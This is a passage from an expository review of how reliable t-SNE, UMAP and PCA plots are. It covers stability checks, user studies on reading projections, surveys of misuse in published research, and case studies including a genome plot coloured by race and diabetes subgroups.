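A projection can look the same on every run and still misrepresent the data, because rerunning it changes only part of the procedure. Most of UMAP's randomness is in arranging the points, not in finding their neighbours. If some sampled points lie slightly closer together by chance, the neighbour lists will reflect that in every run. Many programs also start from a fixed layout, such as a PCA plot, which makes runs more alike without making them more accurate.

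Instability does not prove that a projection is wrong. Four equidistant clusters can appear in several equally faithful arrangements, and two clusters can swap places, which moves all their points a long way without changing the groups.

Nylund and colleagues suggest two remedies. For unstable plots, they show each point's median position over many runs and use colours or ellipses to show how far it moves. For plots that are stable but wrong, they change the data slightly before each run by adding random noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches with little effect on the quality scores. Larger amounts lowered the scores for near neighbours but improved several scores for clusters and overall structure.

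Leaving out points is a weaker test than it sounds, because two random samples that each contain 90% of the data share about 90% of their points and therefore most of their chance patterns. Splitting the data into two separate halves is stricter, but the analyst then has to compare groups instead of individual points. Neither test reveals systematic errors. If t-SNE widens a small gap between two clusters, it will do so in every half, every noisy copy and every run. This matters for plots such as the criticised UMAP figure from the US genome project All of Us, where the problem is how wide the gaps look.

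### Checks and their blind spots

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recall | Parts of the plot where neighbours are wrong | Exaggerated gaps, and whether the new neighbours are almost as close |
| Distance correlation | Distant groups in the wrong places | Small or narrow clusters that overlap |
| Steadiness and cohesiveness | Merged and split clusters | Errors in how the program picks out the groups |
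| Precision and recall of the links | Settings that cannot show the expected clusters | Clusters without labels, and distances between clusters |
| Repeated runs | Accidents of the layout | Accidents of the sample, and gaps that every run exaggerates |
| Runs on altered data | Patterns that depend on a few points | Gaps that every run exaggerates, and small real clusters that noise hides |
| Silhouette in the original features | Gaps that exist mainly in the plot | Real clusters whose gaps are small compared with the noise |

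An average over the whole plot can hide a bad region, so it helps to colour each point by its own recall. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that shows where a plot distorts distances.

None of the scores has a pass mark. De Bodt and colleagues note that nobody knows the best score a two-dimensional plot of a given dataset could reach, so a recall of 30% may be close to the limit or far below it. Analysts can still compare their plot's score with those of other plots of the same data, including a PCA plot and one that places the points at random.

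An analyst can also simulate a single normal distribution with the same number of points and the same covariances as the real data, and plot it with the same settings. If the simulated points form islands like those in the real plot, the islands are no evidence of clusters. If they don't, the real data differ from a single normal distribution, but the reason could be a skewed feature or a curved cloud of points rather than clusters, so the analyst still has to look for a gap between the islands in the original features.

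## Studies with human readers

Scores such as neighbour recall measure what a plot preserves, but not how well people read it. Readers can overlook real clusters, and they can see clusters in random scatter, a bias that psychologists call the clustering illusion. De Bodt and colleagues note that experiments on how people use projections are relatively rare, and they call for larger ones in which participants answer a specific question about the data. Some experiments set tasks with right answers, while others only ask people what they like, and the results don't always agree.

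### Circling clusters in a plot

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested 12 projection methods on 60 people, nearly all of them graduate students and most of them in computer science. The plots showed eight datasets, each with 151 to 1,083 points and three to eight known classes. All the points were grey, so that colours didn't give the classes away, and participants answered by drawing a loop around the points they meant. Each person did four tasks on all 96 plots:

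1. Circle every well-separated cluster.
2. Circle the cluster that contains a marked point. The researchers marked the point with the lowest silhouette score in the original features, which made this a hard case.
3. Circle the cluster nearest to a marked cluster.
4. Circle the densest cluster.

The right answers came from the class labels, with distance and density measured in the original features. Precision is the share of circled points that belong to the right cluster, and recall is the share of that cluster's points that the participant circled. The last column of the table is a rough baseline calculated from the number of classes in each dataset. It gives the precision of someone who picks one true cluster at random and circles it perfectly.

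| Task | Highest precision | Average precision, 12 methods | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all clusters | 89% (UMAP) | 69% | |
| Cluster of a marked point | 86% (UMAP) | 67% | 21% |
| Nearest cluster | 44% (UMAP) | 32% | 28% |
| Densest cluster | 41% (t-SNLE) | 29% | 21% |

UMAP and t-SNE were significantly better than the other ten methods for finding clusters, with a precision and recall of 89% for UMAP and 85% for t-SNE. Participants were also quick with UMAP, taking about 14 seconds per plot. On the marked points, UMAP and t-SNE again had the highest precision, but two older neighbour-based methods had slightly higher recall.

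The results for distance are much worse. Average precision was only a little above random choice, and even the most precise method, UMAP, reached only 44%, with the eighth-highest recall. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a linear method that builds each data point as a sum of a few non-negative parts, had almost the same precision and the highest recall, 75%. Some of that recall probably comes from overlap, because a participant who circles two merged clusters catches the right one along with the wrong one. So the experiment doesn't show which method is best for judging distance, but it gives little reason to trust readers' judgements with any of them. Participants nevertheless rated comparing distances almost as important in their own work as finding clusters (4.03 against 4.36 on a five-point scale).

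Linear methods often did better on density, but not always. t-SNLE, a linear version of t-SNE, had the highest precision, and another linear method that preserves neighbourhoods also beat t-SNE and UMAP. This fits the theory, because the perplexity rule makes wide and narrow clusters about equally big in a t-SNE plot. But among the methods that try to preserve all distances, multidimensional scaling, which is non-linear, beat factor analysis, a linear relative of PCA. PCA came third in precision on both distance and density, though Xia and colleagues had expected it to be the best method for both. NMF's strong results were on distance, although their abstract reports good results on density.

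The experiment tested t-SNE and UMAP under favourable conditions. For the eight methods with a setting for the number of neighbours, a separate group of 20 students picked the best of five settings for each dataset, knowing how many classes there were and how large each one was. They chose a perplexity of 5 for t-SNE on three datasets and 40 on three others. An analyst with unlabelled data wouldn't have that information about the classes. Xia and colleagues also chose only datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection, so the results can't show how often people see clusters in data that have none.

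Asking readers to draw loops around clusters is a stricter test than asking them to count clusters. Ventocilla and Riveiro (2020) compared eight projection methods and had people estimate the number of clusters, but a reader can get the count right while grouping the points wrongly. In the sixteen-point example, a reader who sees the two rows and a reader who sees the two k-means halves both answer "two".

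### Comparing a plot with a moving view

Xia and colleagues asked whether people could find the classes in a plot. *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2026), a chapter of Lakshika's doctoral thesis, instead tests whether the plot gives the same impression of the data as a view that doesn't distort distances. That view is a "tour", an animation that moves smoothly through many linear projections, so the viewer sees the data from changing angles, as if walking around an object.

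The 127 participants were crowd workers with no knowledge of the data. Each saw 20 pairs, made up of a still plot and a tour, and said whether the two showed the same data. They did in 15 of the pairs, which gave 1,905 judgements to analyse. The other five pairs were included to stop people from always answering "same" and to check that they were paying attention.

Each dataset had four features and three clusters of different shapes and sizes, such as a spiral, a cube or a cone. Two of the clusters were close together and the third was farther away. Lakshika varied the distances so that the clusters ranged from strongly overlapping to clearly separate, and drew the plots with five neighbour embeddings at their default settings: t-SNE, UMAP and the newer PHATE, TriMAP and PaCMAP.

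Lakshika reports how the answers changed as the clusters moved apart. The table converts these results into odds, the number of "same" answers for every "different" one:

| Method | Change in the odds of "same" from the least to the most separated clusters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 3.2 times as high | 0.02 |
| PaCMAP | 1.7 times as high | 0.29 |
| TriMAP | unchanged | 0.95 |
| PHATE | 0.4 times as high | 0.09 |
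| t-SNE | 0.07 times as high | below 0.001 |

If 70% of people matched the plot to the tour when the clusters were least separated, the model would predict 88% for UMAP and 15% for t-SNE at the greatest separation. A second measure of separation, based on the smallest gap between clusters, gave the same pattern. Only the UMAP and t-SNE trends are statistically significant.

t-SNE plots became harder to recognise as the clusters became easier to tell apart. One dataset with widely separated clusters shows how this can happen. The UMAP plot had three distinct islands, as in the tour, but the t-SNE plot shrank the gaps and split one cluster in two, so a viewer saw four groups. On another dataset, where the separation was small, 67% of answers were correct for t-SNE and none for UMAP, but each figure comes from at most six judgements.

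This seems to contradict Xia and colleagues, who found t-SNE almost as good as UMAP, but different settings may explain much of the disagreement. Their t-SNE plots used a perplexity that people had chosen for each dataset, while Lakshika's used the default. Van der Hoorn and colleagues had already found that t-SNE at its default settings broke up bundles of nerve fibres. The tasks also differ. Wrong distances between clusters don't matter when viewers only circle the clusters, but viewers may notice them when comparing the plot with a tour.

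Lakshika's results for UMAP need some caution. The analysis covers only the pairs that showed the same data. A participant who answered "same" whenever both displays had three groups would have been right every time UMAP drew three groups, without noticing anything else about the data. Lakshika could have used the pairs with different data to estimate how often this happened, since those datasets also had three clusters each, but used them only as a control. The data are also easy, with only four features and three clusters. As Lakshika notes, PCA almost always gives a useful plot of three clusters, so the results may not carry over to data with ten clusters and thousands of features.

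### The dataset matters more than the reader

An experiment with sixty participants is still small if it uses only eight datasets. Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013), in *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, first planned an ordinary user study, but their pilot, with five people and six datasets, showed that the results depended strongly on the data and hardly at all on who was looking. They therefore had two trained coders look at 816 displays of 75 datasets and rate how well each of 5,460 coloured classes was separated from the rest.

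The displays used PCA, a version of PCA that tolerates outliers, multidimensional scaling and t-SNE. Each appeared as a flat plot, as a grid of plots showing every pair of dimensions, or as a three-dimensional plot the viewer could rotate. The flat plot was often good enough. When it wasn't, the most promising next step was to try another projection method in two dimensions. The grid of plots occasionally revealed more. The rotating plot rarely helped and often made the classes harder to separate, even on artificial datasets designed to favour it.

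These results support the advice to look at further principal components, but only after trying a different method. They apply to analysts checking classes they already know, because the coders saw the classes in colour. Colour makes it easy to see whether the points of a known group stay together, but it doesn't show whether a reader would have found the group without colour.

Sedlmair and colleagues also tried to replace the coders with two automatic measures of class separation. The measures conflicted strongly with the human judgements on half of the 816 displays. An analyst who ranks plots by such a measure may therefore pick one in which a person would not find the classes clearly separated.

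Sedlmair and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lewis and others, in which 36 people judged the quality of plots of seven datasets made with nine methods. The experts largely agreed with one another, while the novices did not. Agreement among experts is necessary but not sufficient for trusting their judgments, since they can share a wrong impression.

### What people prefer

Xia and colleagues had participants rank the 12 plots of each dataset by how well each plot separated the clusters. UMAP came first and t-SNE second, while PCA came tenth and NMF last. These rankings matched participants' performance at finding clusters fairly well, with correlations of about 0.75. But they would mislead an analyst who wanted to compare distances, because NMF had the highest recall and nearly the highest precision on that task.

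People may also like a plot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied a bias towards eye-catching projections. The same bias could affect tools built on preferences, such as the one in *DumbleDR* (2021), which is designed to predict which projections people will judge to be good. Such a tool can learn what looks convincing, but t-SNE can produce almost the same plot from much weaker clusters.

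Ratings are also the only evidence that compares trees with representative points. Alongside their automatic benchmark, Ofek and Somech recruited 12 computer science students and graduates familiar with data analysis. The participants learned about a dataset, saw its clusters in a two-dimensional plot, and then rated explanations of the clusters from 1 to 7 without knowing which method had produced them. The study had 36 evaluations across 12 clusterings of data about wines, student course evaluations, and communities and crime.

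| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real data point nearest the cluster's centroid | 1.7 |
| Path through a decision tree | 3.42 |
| SkopeRules (rules taken from many decision trees) | 3.71 |
| Cluster-Explorer (Ofek and Somech's own rules) | 5.92 |

Participants found the representative points too complex and not user-friendly. This fits Poché and colleagues' objection that a real example doesn't show which of its features matter. Participants liked the accuracy of SkopeRules but disliked its limited coverage of the clusters. They found the trees concise but penalised them for their errors.

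That last comment reveals a weakness in the design. Participants knew a rule's error rate only because every rule came with its coverage and separation error, while the representative points came with no such figures. The ratings put the three kinds of rules in the same order as the automatic score, which Ofek and Somech take as support for that score. But the score is made up of coverage, separation error and rule length, and participants could see all three, so their ratings may partly repeat the numbers they had been given.

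The gap between the trees and SkopeRules is also too small to mean much with 12 people. The gap between the representative points and everything else is large, which is reasonable evidence that analysts don't like being given a single data point as the whole explanation. The experiment didn't test whether they would also understand the cluster less well, because nobody had to use the explanations.

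### Sorting new items with a prototype

Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, gave people a task, and explaining clusters with real data points worked well. Their clustering method describes each cluster by a prototype, the member that best represents it, and by the few features that matter most for it. They compared it with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method for finding topics in text, which describes each cluster by its most probable features.

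The data were recipes, which need no special training to understand. The 24 participants each saw 16 recipes, with only the ingredients listed, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the recipes, each cluster was described by the ingredients in its prototype, and for the other half by the same number of top ingredients from LDA. Half of the participants started with the prototypes and half with the LDA lists, so that practice would not favour either.

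Participants sorted 85.9% of the recipes correctly with prototypes and 71.3% with the LDA lists, or about 165 and 137 out of 192. Guessing would have been right 17% to 25% of the time. The two methods had assigned these recipes to the same clusters, so the difference came from the descriptions. People took about 32 seconds per question with either description.

One likely reason is that the ingredients of a real recipe belong together. Suppose half of the recipes in a pasta cluster use cream and half use tomatoes. A list of the most common ingredients would include both, though few cooks combine them. Centroids have the same problem when there are many features. If the data record only whether each ingredient is present, the centroid is the share of recipes containing each one, so its largest entries would form a list much like LDA's. The experiment is only indirect evidence for medoids over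 centroids, because Kim and colleagues did not test a centroid.

The participants did not notice that they did almost 15 percentage points better with one kind of description, and when asked, they showed no significant preference for either. A preference survey would have missed this difference, which is a good reason to treat the ratings of Cluster-Explorer only as evidence of what people prefer.

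Even so, the two experiments are compatible. Kim and colleagues compared a prototype with a list of common features, while Ofek and Somech compared a representative point with rules. A recipe is also a short list of familiar words, unlike a row of survey answers or crime statistics. A real data point probably explains a cluster well when a reader can take in all of it at once and already knows what its parts mean.

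The method identifies which of the prototype's ingredients define the cluster, but participants weren't shown this, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking those ingredients would help. The experiment also used a single set of recipes, and the researchers reran LDA until the true clusters were easy to see in its output. An analyst with messier clusters may not see the same benefit.

### Tests of understanding with documents

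Recent work on clusters of documents has also moved towards tasks. *ProxAnn* (2025) proposes a protocol that copies what analysts do when they sort texts into categories:

1. The participant reads a sample of documents and keywords from one cluster and decides what category they represent.
2. The participant reads further documents and judges how well each fits that category.
3. The participant ranks documents by how representative they are of it.

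The protocol also has a version in which a language model takes the participant's place. Like the recipe experiment, the protocol tests whether someone can apply an explanation to new cases, but its purpose is to evaluate the clustering. If people sort the new documents badly, the sample documents may have been poorly chosen or the cluster may have no common theme, and the result alone doesn't show which.

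*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) compares two styles of text label by measuring how reliably people can match clusters to their labels. Annotators looked at a cluster and chose the label that fitted it best from several of the same style, then repeated the task with the other style, on 50 clusters from each of four fields of science. The paper argues that asking people which style is better would reveal little. Centroids and trees raise the same problem of how to compare different kinds of explanation.

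The annotators were the researchers themselves, and even they found the technical vocabulary difficult. On one set of 50 botany clusters, two of them chose the same label for 38. When two careful readers agree on only 76% of the labels, an accuracy of 90% can hardly be measured with confidence. Experiments on specialised data therefore need participants who know the field, and they are harder to recruit than crowd workers.

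### Comparing all three explanations

None of these experiments showed people centroids, a plot and a tree for the same clusters and then tested them on questions with right answers. Ofek and Somech came closest. Their participants saw all three kinds of explanation, if the point nearest the centroid counts as a centroid, but the researchers showed the plot only as background and collected ratings instead of answers.

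An experiment comparing the three explanations would be hard to make fair, because each suits a different task. Sorting new items into clusters favours the tree, because a reader can follow its questions mechanically and score as high as the tree's agreement with the cluster labels without understanding the clusters. Readers can't do this task with a t-SNE plot unless the program can place new points on it. Judging whether there is a gap between two clusters favours the plot, because the tree's thresholds and the centroids don't show gaps. However, readers of the plot may be confident and wrong about how wide the gap is.

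A fair test would therefore need several tasks, perhaps based on the questions readers ask about a cluster. Participants would sort new items, name the features that distinguish two clusters, and say whether the clusters are really separate. For the last task, some datasets would need to have no clusters. Either all the explanations or none of them would include an error rate. Since results depend so much on the data, we would probably learn more from 20 participants and 50 datasets than from 50 participants and a handful of datasets.

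## Published analyses: reviews of practice and four cases

Researchers set the tasks in those experiments and knew the right answers in advance. In published research, analysts choose the question, the method and the settings, and readers usually see only the finished figure. Two recent reviews examined how analysts use projections under these conditions, but neither covers centroids or trees.

### Projections in visual analytics

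Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed papers on interactive software for exploring data by eye. They found 312 papers in the main visualization journals and conferences since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared, and kept the 136 that used an existing projection method as part of a system or analysis. t-SNE appears in 75 of these, more than twice as many as any other method. UMAP, which dates only from 2018, appears in 31.

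They define misuse as using a method to study a structure that it doesn't aim to preserve. To apply this definition, they sorted the papers' uses of projections into seven tasks and decided from earlier experiments which methods suit each one:

| Task | Methods they consider suitable |
|---|---|
| Find the near neighbours of a point | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Find clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
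| Judge the distance between points | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Judge how separate known classes are | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Judge the distance between clusters | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Judge the density of clusters | PCA, multidimensional scaling |

Most papers used a suitable method for the first three tasks, but a much smaller share did for the other four. t-SNE accounts for the most misuse and UMAP for the second most. PCA and multidimensional scaling were misused in around half of the papers that used them, and UMAP's share must be at least that high because it has the highest ratio of misuse to use among the four common methods. An analyst who used PCA for one of the seven tasks chosen at random would misuse it three times in seven, or 43% of the time. The seven tasks are not equally common, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that analysts were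 not matching the method to the task.

Jeon and colleagues interpret the good results on the first three tasks as a sign that researchers choose t-SNE and UMAP properly when they need them. A simpler explanation is that researchers use t-SNE without considering whether it suits the task. If they used it for everything, they would score perfectly on those three tasks and zero on the other four.

The table is open to dispute in two places. It lists t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers, partly because participants in the experiment by Xia and colleagues used them well to decide which cluster a marked point belonged to. That is a different task from noticing that a point is far from everything else, and Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE pulls extreme outliers back towards the other points. If outliers moved to the lower half of the table, the count of misuse would rise. The table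 also cites Xia and colleagues as evidence that PCA lets people compare the distances between clusters more accurately, yet UMAP had the highest precision on that task and every method did poorly. The computational tests are better evidence for using PCA to compare distances.

Classifying the papers also involved judgement. Two people did it independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They settled their differences in three rounds of discussion. When a paper didn't state its task, they inferred it from the examples. If an example showed someone drawing a loop around a group of points to inspect it, they recorded the task as finding clusters. The figures are therefore reliable enough to show that misuse is common in this field, but not to rank methods with similar results.

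In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. Others wrote that t-SNE was a "default option" or that fast programs existed for it. Several defended UMAP as faithful to the data without citing anything, and others cited the original UMAP paper to claim that it preserves large-scale structure, though later tests often contradict this. In one paper, the researchers called t-SNE stable because its optimization is non-convex, which is backwards, since a non-convex problem can have many solutions.

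Published warnings seem to have had little effect. Well-known guides to reading t-SNE and UMAP plots appeared in 2016 and 2019, and Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at later papers. They also found that almost none of the papers reported settings such as the perplexity, so readers usually cannot check whether different settings would have changed the plot.

### What the users and the specialists said

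To find out why misuse persists, the team interviewed 12 people who regularly use projections. Six were visual-analytics researchers, and the other six worked in fields such as chemistry, bioinformatics and computer vision. Five had trouble choosing a final plot because the result varied so much with the settings. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four people could hardly tell the three methods apart.

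Social pressure also influenced the choice of method. Three participants used UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise anything less familiar. Five had followed recommendations from colleagues, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

Most worryingly, eight of the 12 said they had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups, and four of those eight did so without knowing what the settings do. A gap in such a plot is very weak evidence of real separation, because the analyst might have kept going until a gap appeared. If each of ten settings had an independent 20% chance of showing a false gap, at least one plot would show one 89% of the time. Because the plots share the same data, the actual figure would be lower,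 but still above 20%.

A sample of twelve people, half of them recruited through one university, is too small and narrow to show how common these habits are. But the participants did reveal a mechanism that the review of papers could not, because authors don't report in a methods section that they tried settings until the clusters looked good.

The team then interviewed eight specialists in projection methods. All eight agreed that misuse persists, which is unsurprising because the team had recruited researchers who work on the problem. Five blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, because people who want to try other methods struggle to find a program that runs. Jeon and colleagues point out that usable programs for several alternatives already exist, so the obstacle may be that few people have heard of them. Two specialists mentioned a human preference for well-separated clusters.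 One said false findings were "undoubtedly occurring somewhere at this very moment", but the study identified none.

In a 2025 draft, Jeon and colleagues recommended handing the choice of method and settings to a program. In the final version, they recommend that software do the repetitive work and the analyst make the final decision, because people who never make these choices may never learn to recognise a bad plot. For now, they suggest naming the task first, choosing a method and a quality score that match it, tuning the settings against that score, and marking the points that the plot places badly. Tuning against a score is better than tuning by eye, but the score has to penalise false gaps, which neighbour recall, for example, does not.

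### Projections in the sciences

Practice differs outside visualization research. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) first counted citations of 78 projection methods in 21,249 papers from 20 subject areas, excluding computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the most cited. Citations probably understate PCA use, since many people use such an old method without citing its origin.

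They then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. PCA was by far the most common method in these papers. One reason may be the number of features in the data. Papers that reported it averaged 2,186 features in biology and 751 in chemistry, but only 19 in business and 12 in physics. With a dozen features, a reader can make sense of the loadings, which t-SNE doesn't provide.

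Cashman and colleagues started from 52,141 search results, dropped papers with five citations or fewer, and read only papers that had a plot and that their library software could download. The 71 papers are therefore not a random sample of science. Jeon is also a co-author of this review, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

Scientists also use the plots for different tasks than the ones visualization researchers usually test. The scientists compared several clusters in 46 of the 71 papers, gave a meaning to axes or regions of the plot in 34, and discussed outliers in only five. They rarely counted clusters, a standard task in visualization experiments, because they usually knew the groups already and wanted to see whether their measurements could tell them apart.

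Cashman and colleagues call this use confirmatory and found it more often than open exploration. In one example, researchers measured honey with an "electronic tongue", a set of electrodes that respond to dissolved substances, and used a PCA plot to show that honeys from different flowers separated. In another, chemists reported that PCA could not clearly separate three species of turmeric. They then separated the species with a method that looks for directions that distinguish known classes.

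The review objects in general to using PCA to find clusters, because people find them less accurately in PCA plots than in t-SNE or UMAP plots. That objection is too broad, because PCA can hide a gap between groups but never widens one. If honeys from two flowers are clearly apart in the plot, they are at least as far apart in the measurements, so the plot supports the conclusion about honey, at least for the samples at hand. An overlap is much weaker evidence that two groups are alike, because two species of turmeric may differ in a component that the plot leaves out.

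The second turmeric analysis has the opposite weakness. When the features outnumber the samples, a method that uses the class labels can separate even meaningless groups, as happened in the plot fitted to random group averages. A fair test would hold back some of the chemists' 42 samples, fit the directions to the rest, and check whether the held-back samples fall into the right groups.

Other practices that Cashman and colleagues criticise are harder to defend:

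- Some researchers treated the four quadrants of a plot as four clusters. The quadrants exist in any plot, including one of a single round cloud.
- Some drew ellipses or rectangles around groups, which can take in points that are far away in the original data.
- Some interpreted the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them.
- One team used a neural network to reduce images of mouse brain activity to two numbers each, then compared the average distance from the centre of each group across experimental conditions. The network may stretch some regions more than others, so a larger radius in the plot need not mean more varied brain activity. The team could have measured the spread in the original images.

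They also criticise t-tests on the results of PCA, arguing that the analyst uses the data twice. This is right when the groups come from clustering the same data, but wrong when the analyst knew the groups beforehand, as with treated and untreated animals, because the labels then play no part in choosing the components. A t-test on the first component is then legitimate, though it shows a difference in a weighted sum of the features and not in any particular feature.

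One of the sampled papers shows what good practice can look like. Researchers measured hundreds of chemical signals per sample to study a drug's effect on fly brains. A PCA plot separated the treated flies from the others on the second component, and the loadings showed which signals contributed most. The researchers found the precise differences hard to interpret from these plots, so they tested the individual molecules. They used the projection to decide what to measure and drew the conclusion from the measurements. Testing many signals still requires a correction for their number, since 300 signals with no real difference would yield about 15 false positives at the usual 5% level.

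Cashman and colleagues describe misinterpretation as common but give no count. They found that most papers named the software and described how the data were prepared but left out optional settings, probably because the researchers had kept the defaults. Even a paper that reports this much can leave doubt about what the program did. Irizarry updated his critique of UMAP in February 2025 after rerunning the code with newer packages. He also made sure the program treated its input as a table of distances, because it would still draw a plot if it treated the distances as features.

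### A genome plot coloured by race

The reviews show how often analysts choose an unsuitable method, but not how often they reach a wrong conclusion, since an analyst who reads distances from a t-SNE plot may happen to be right. Individual cases can show how a failure happens. They can't show how common it is, because people write about analyses that provoked an argument. The four cases below involve a UMAP plot, PCA plots, centroids and written summaries.

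All of Us is a US research programme that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers. In 2024 it published a UMAP plot of its participants' genomes, coloured by the race each person had reported. The plot appeared to contain clearly defined clusters that largely matched the colours.

Critics objected that the figure falsely implied that race is biologically determined. They also said it simplified both genetic ancestry, which varies gradually and mixes in every generation, and the social history of racial categories. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes the apparent clusters as an artifact of UMAP and notes that the figure doesn't show how uncertain the positions are.

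"Artifact" covers two claims. The first is that the gaps between groups are unreliable, which the theory of these methods strongly supports. UMAP adjusts its scale to the local density, so groups take up space roughly according to how many people they contain. In a sample of 1,000 people, 450 might have ancestry almost entirely from one region, 450 almost entirely from another, and 100 might be spread evenly between the two. On a scale of ancestry, those 100 people would fill nearly the whole range. In a UMAP plot they would get something like a tenth of the area, and some might be drawn inside one of the large groups. A reader would see two separate groups, although the data form a continuum with most people near the ends.

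The second claim, that the plot shows nothing real, goes too far. Self-reported race correlates with genetic ancestry in the United States, since both depend on where a person's ancestors lived. A plot that preserves near neighbours will therefore put many people of the same reported race close together. The correlation doesn't imply sharp boundaries or show what causes differences between groups, but the colours would show some pattern in almost any projection.

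A more informative figure would show the distribution of estimated ancestry proportions within each reported category, including the people who fall between the large groups. It would be less striking, but it would answer the question about race directly.

The defence that a plot is only exploratory is also weaker here. A biologist who misreads a gap between cell types can test the genes in the next experiment, but most readers of a prominent paper about human populations cannot run such a test, and people share the figure without its caption.

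### Elhaik's colours

PCA plots have for decades been a standard tool in population genetics for inferring where populations came from and how they mixed. In a 2022 paper in *Scientific Reports*, the geneticist Eran Elhaik argued that PCA results can be artifacts of the data and that an analyst can easily manipulate them to get a desired outcome.

In one test, he treated colours as populations. Each colour has three features, its amounts of red, green and blue, so the true distances between colours are known. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and black is (0, 0, 0). He could change the apparent relationships between the colours by changing which ones he included and how many copies of each.

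A short calculation with two samples shows why this works. The first sample has 100 copies of each of the four colours, and the second has 100 copies each of red, green and black but only 10 of blue. The table gives distances in the data and in the plot of the first two components.

| | In the data | Plot, equal groups | Plot, 10 blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red to green | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Red to blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
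| Red to black | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Blue to black | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Share of variance in the plot | | 89% | 94% |

When the groups are equal in size, red, green and blue form a triangle with black in the middle. A geneticist who saw populations arranged this way might conclude that black is a mixture of the other three, although it contains none of them. When there are only 10 copies of blue, blue almost coincides with black, and someone might conclude that the two are closely related. The plots differ only in their sample sizes, and the more misleading one accounts for a higher share of the variance.

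A small group contributes little variance, so the difference between blue and black appears on the third component, where they are 0.99 apart. An analyst who plotted that component would see the error at once.

The warning about origins and migrations was sound, but population geneticists had described much of this before. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that gradients and waves in maps of genetic components can arise mathematically whenever nearby populations resemble each other. Others had taken these patterns as traces of ancient migrations. In 2009, Gil McVean showed how the positions in a PCA plot follow from the average time since pairs of genomes shared an ancestor, and discussed how uneven sampling distorts the plot.

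The evidence for the broader conclusion, that PCA is unreliable in genetics, is much weaker, because the colour example shows that a plot can mislead but not that typical plots do. Real genetic data have hundreds of thousands of features, and geneticists can compare a PCA plot with facts that PCA never used. In a well-known study of Europeans, also from 2008, Novembre and others found that the first two components resembled a map of Europe. Using these components, they placed half of the people within about 310 kilometres of their reported origin, which would not have worked if the components were arbitrary. It worked partly because the sample covered the continent fairly well, a condition that the colour example does not meet.

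Elhaik also wrote that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies should be reevaluated. That range is an estimate of how many studies used PCA, not how many reached a wrong conclusion. Many used PCA for purposes other than reading ancestry from a plot, such as correcting for population differences when searching for disease genes. He criticised this use too, but that criticism needs separate evidence, because researchers commonly include ten or more components and the first two play no special role.

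Before interpreting a group's position between two others, an analyst can redraw the plot with equal numbers from each group. If the group moves, its original position was partly due to the sampling.

### Diabetes subgroups

Centroids matter most when doctors use them to classify new patients. In 2018, Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues clustered 8,980 newly diagnosed adults with diabetes in southern Sweden using six measures: age at diagnosis, body mass index, long-term blood sugar, an antibody that marks autoimmune diabetes, and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. They reported five subgroups, one of them autoimmune, and found similar subgroups in other Scandinavian cohorts. Doctors can place a new patient in the subgroup with the nearest centroid.

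Patients in the insulin-resistant subgroup had a higher risk of kidney disease, and those in the subgroup with low insulin production had more eye disease. These differences are better evidence than the usual comparison of centroids, because the clustering had not used the complications. An ordinary test for a difference between clusters is misleading only for the features used to form them.

Ahlqvist and colleagues presented the subgroups as a step towards tailoring treatment. John Dennis and colleagues tested that use in 2019 with data from two large drug trials. They found the same subgroups and confirmed that they differed in how the disease progressed. Then they compared the subgroups with models based on simple clinical measures:

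- For worsening blood sugar, age at diagnosis alone explained about as much of the variation as the subgroups did.
- For kidney disease, a patient's kidney function at the start was a better predictor.
- For choosing a drug, models using measures such as sex, age, body mass index and blood sugar outperformed the subgroups.

We should expect this result if patients vary continuously. Suppose a risk rises steadily with one normally distributed measure, and we replace the measure with a label for the upper or lower half. The two halves average 0.80 standard deviations above and below the mean, so the labels keep 0.80², or 64%, of the measure's variance. The other 36% is variation among patients in the same half, which the labels leave out. A few subgroups built from several measures usually keep less of each measure's variance.

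The label also doesn't show how close the assignment was. A patient at a distance of 1.00 from one centroid and 1.02 from another gets the same label as a patient in the middle of the first subgroup. A small change in weight or blood sugar can move the first patient to a different subgroup without any change in the disease. In a German study that reassessed patients after five years, nearly a quarter had changed subgroup. Some of this movement may reflect real changes, since treatment alters several of the measures.

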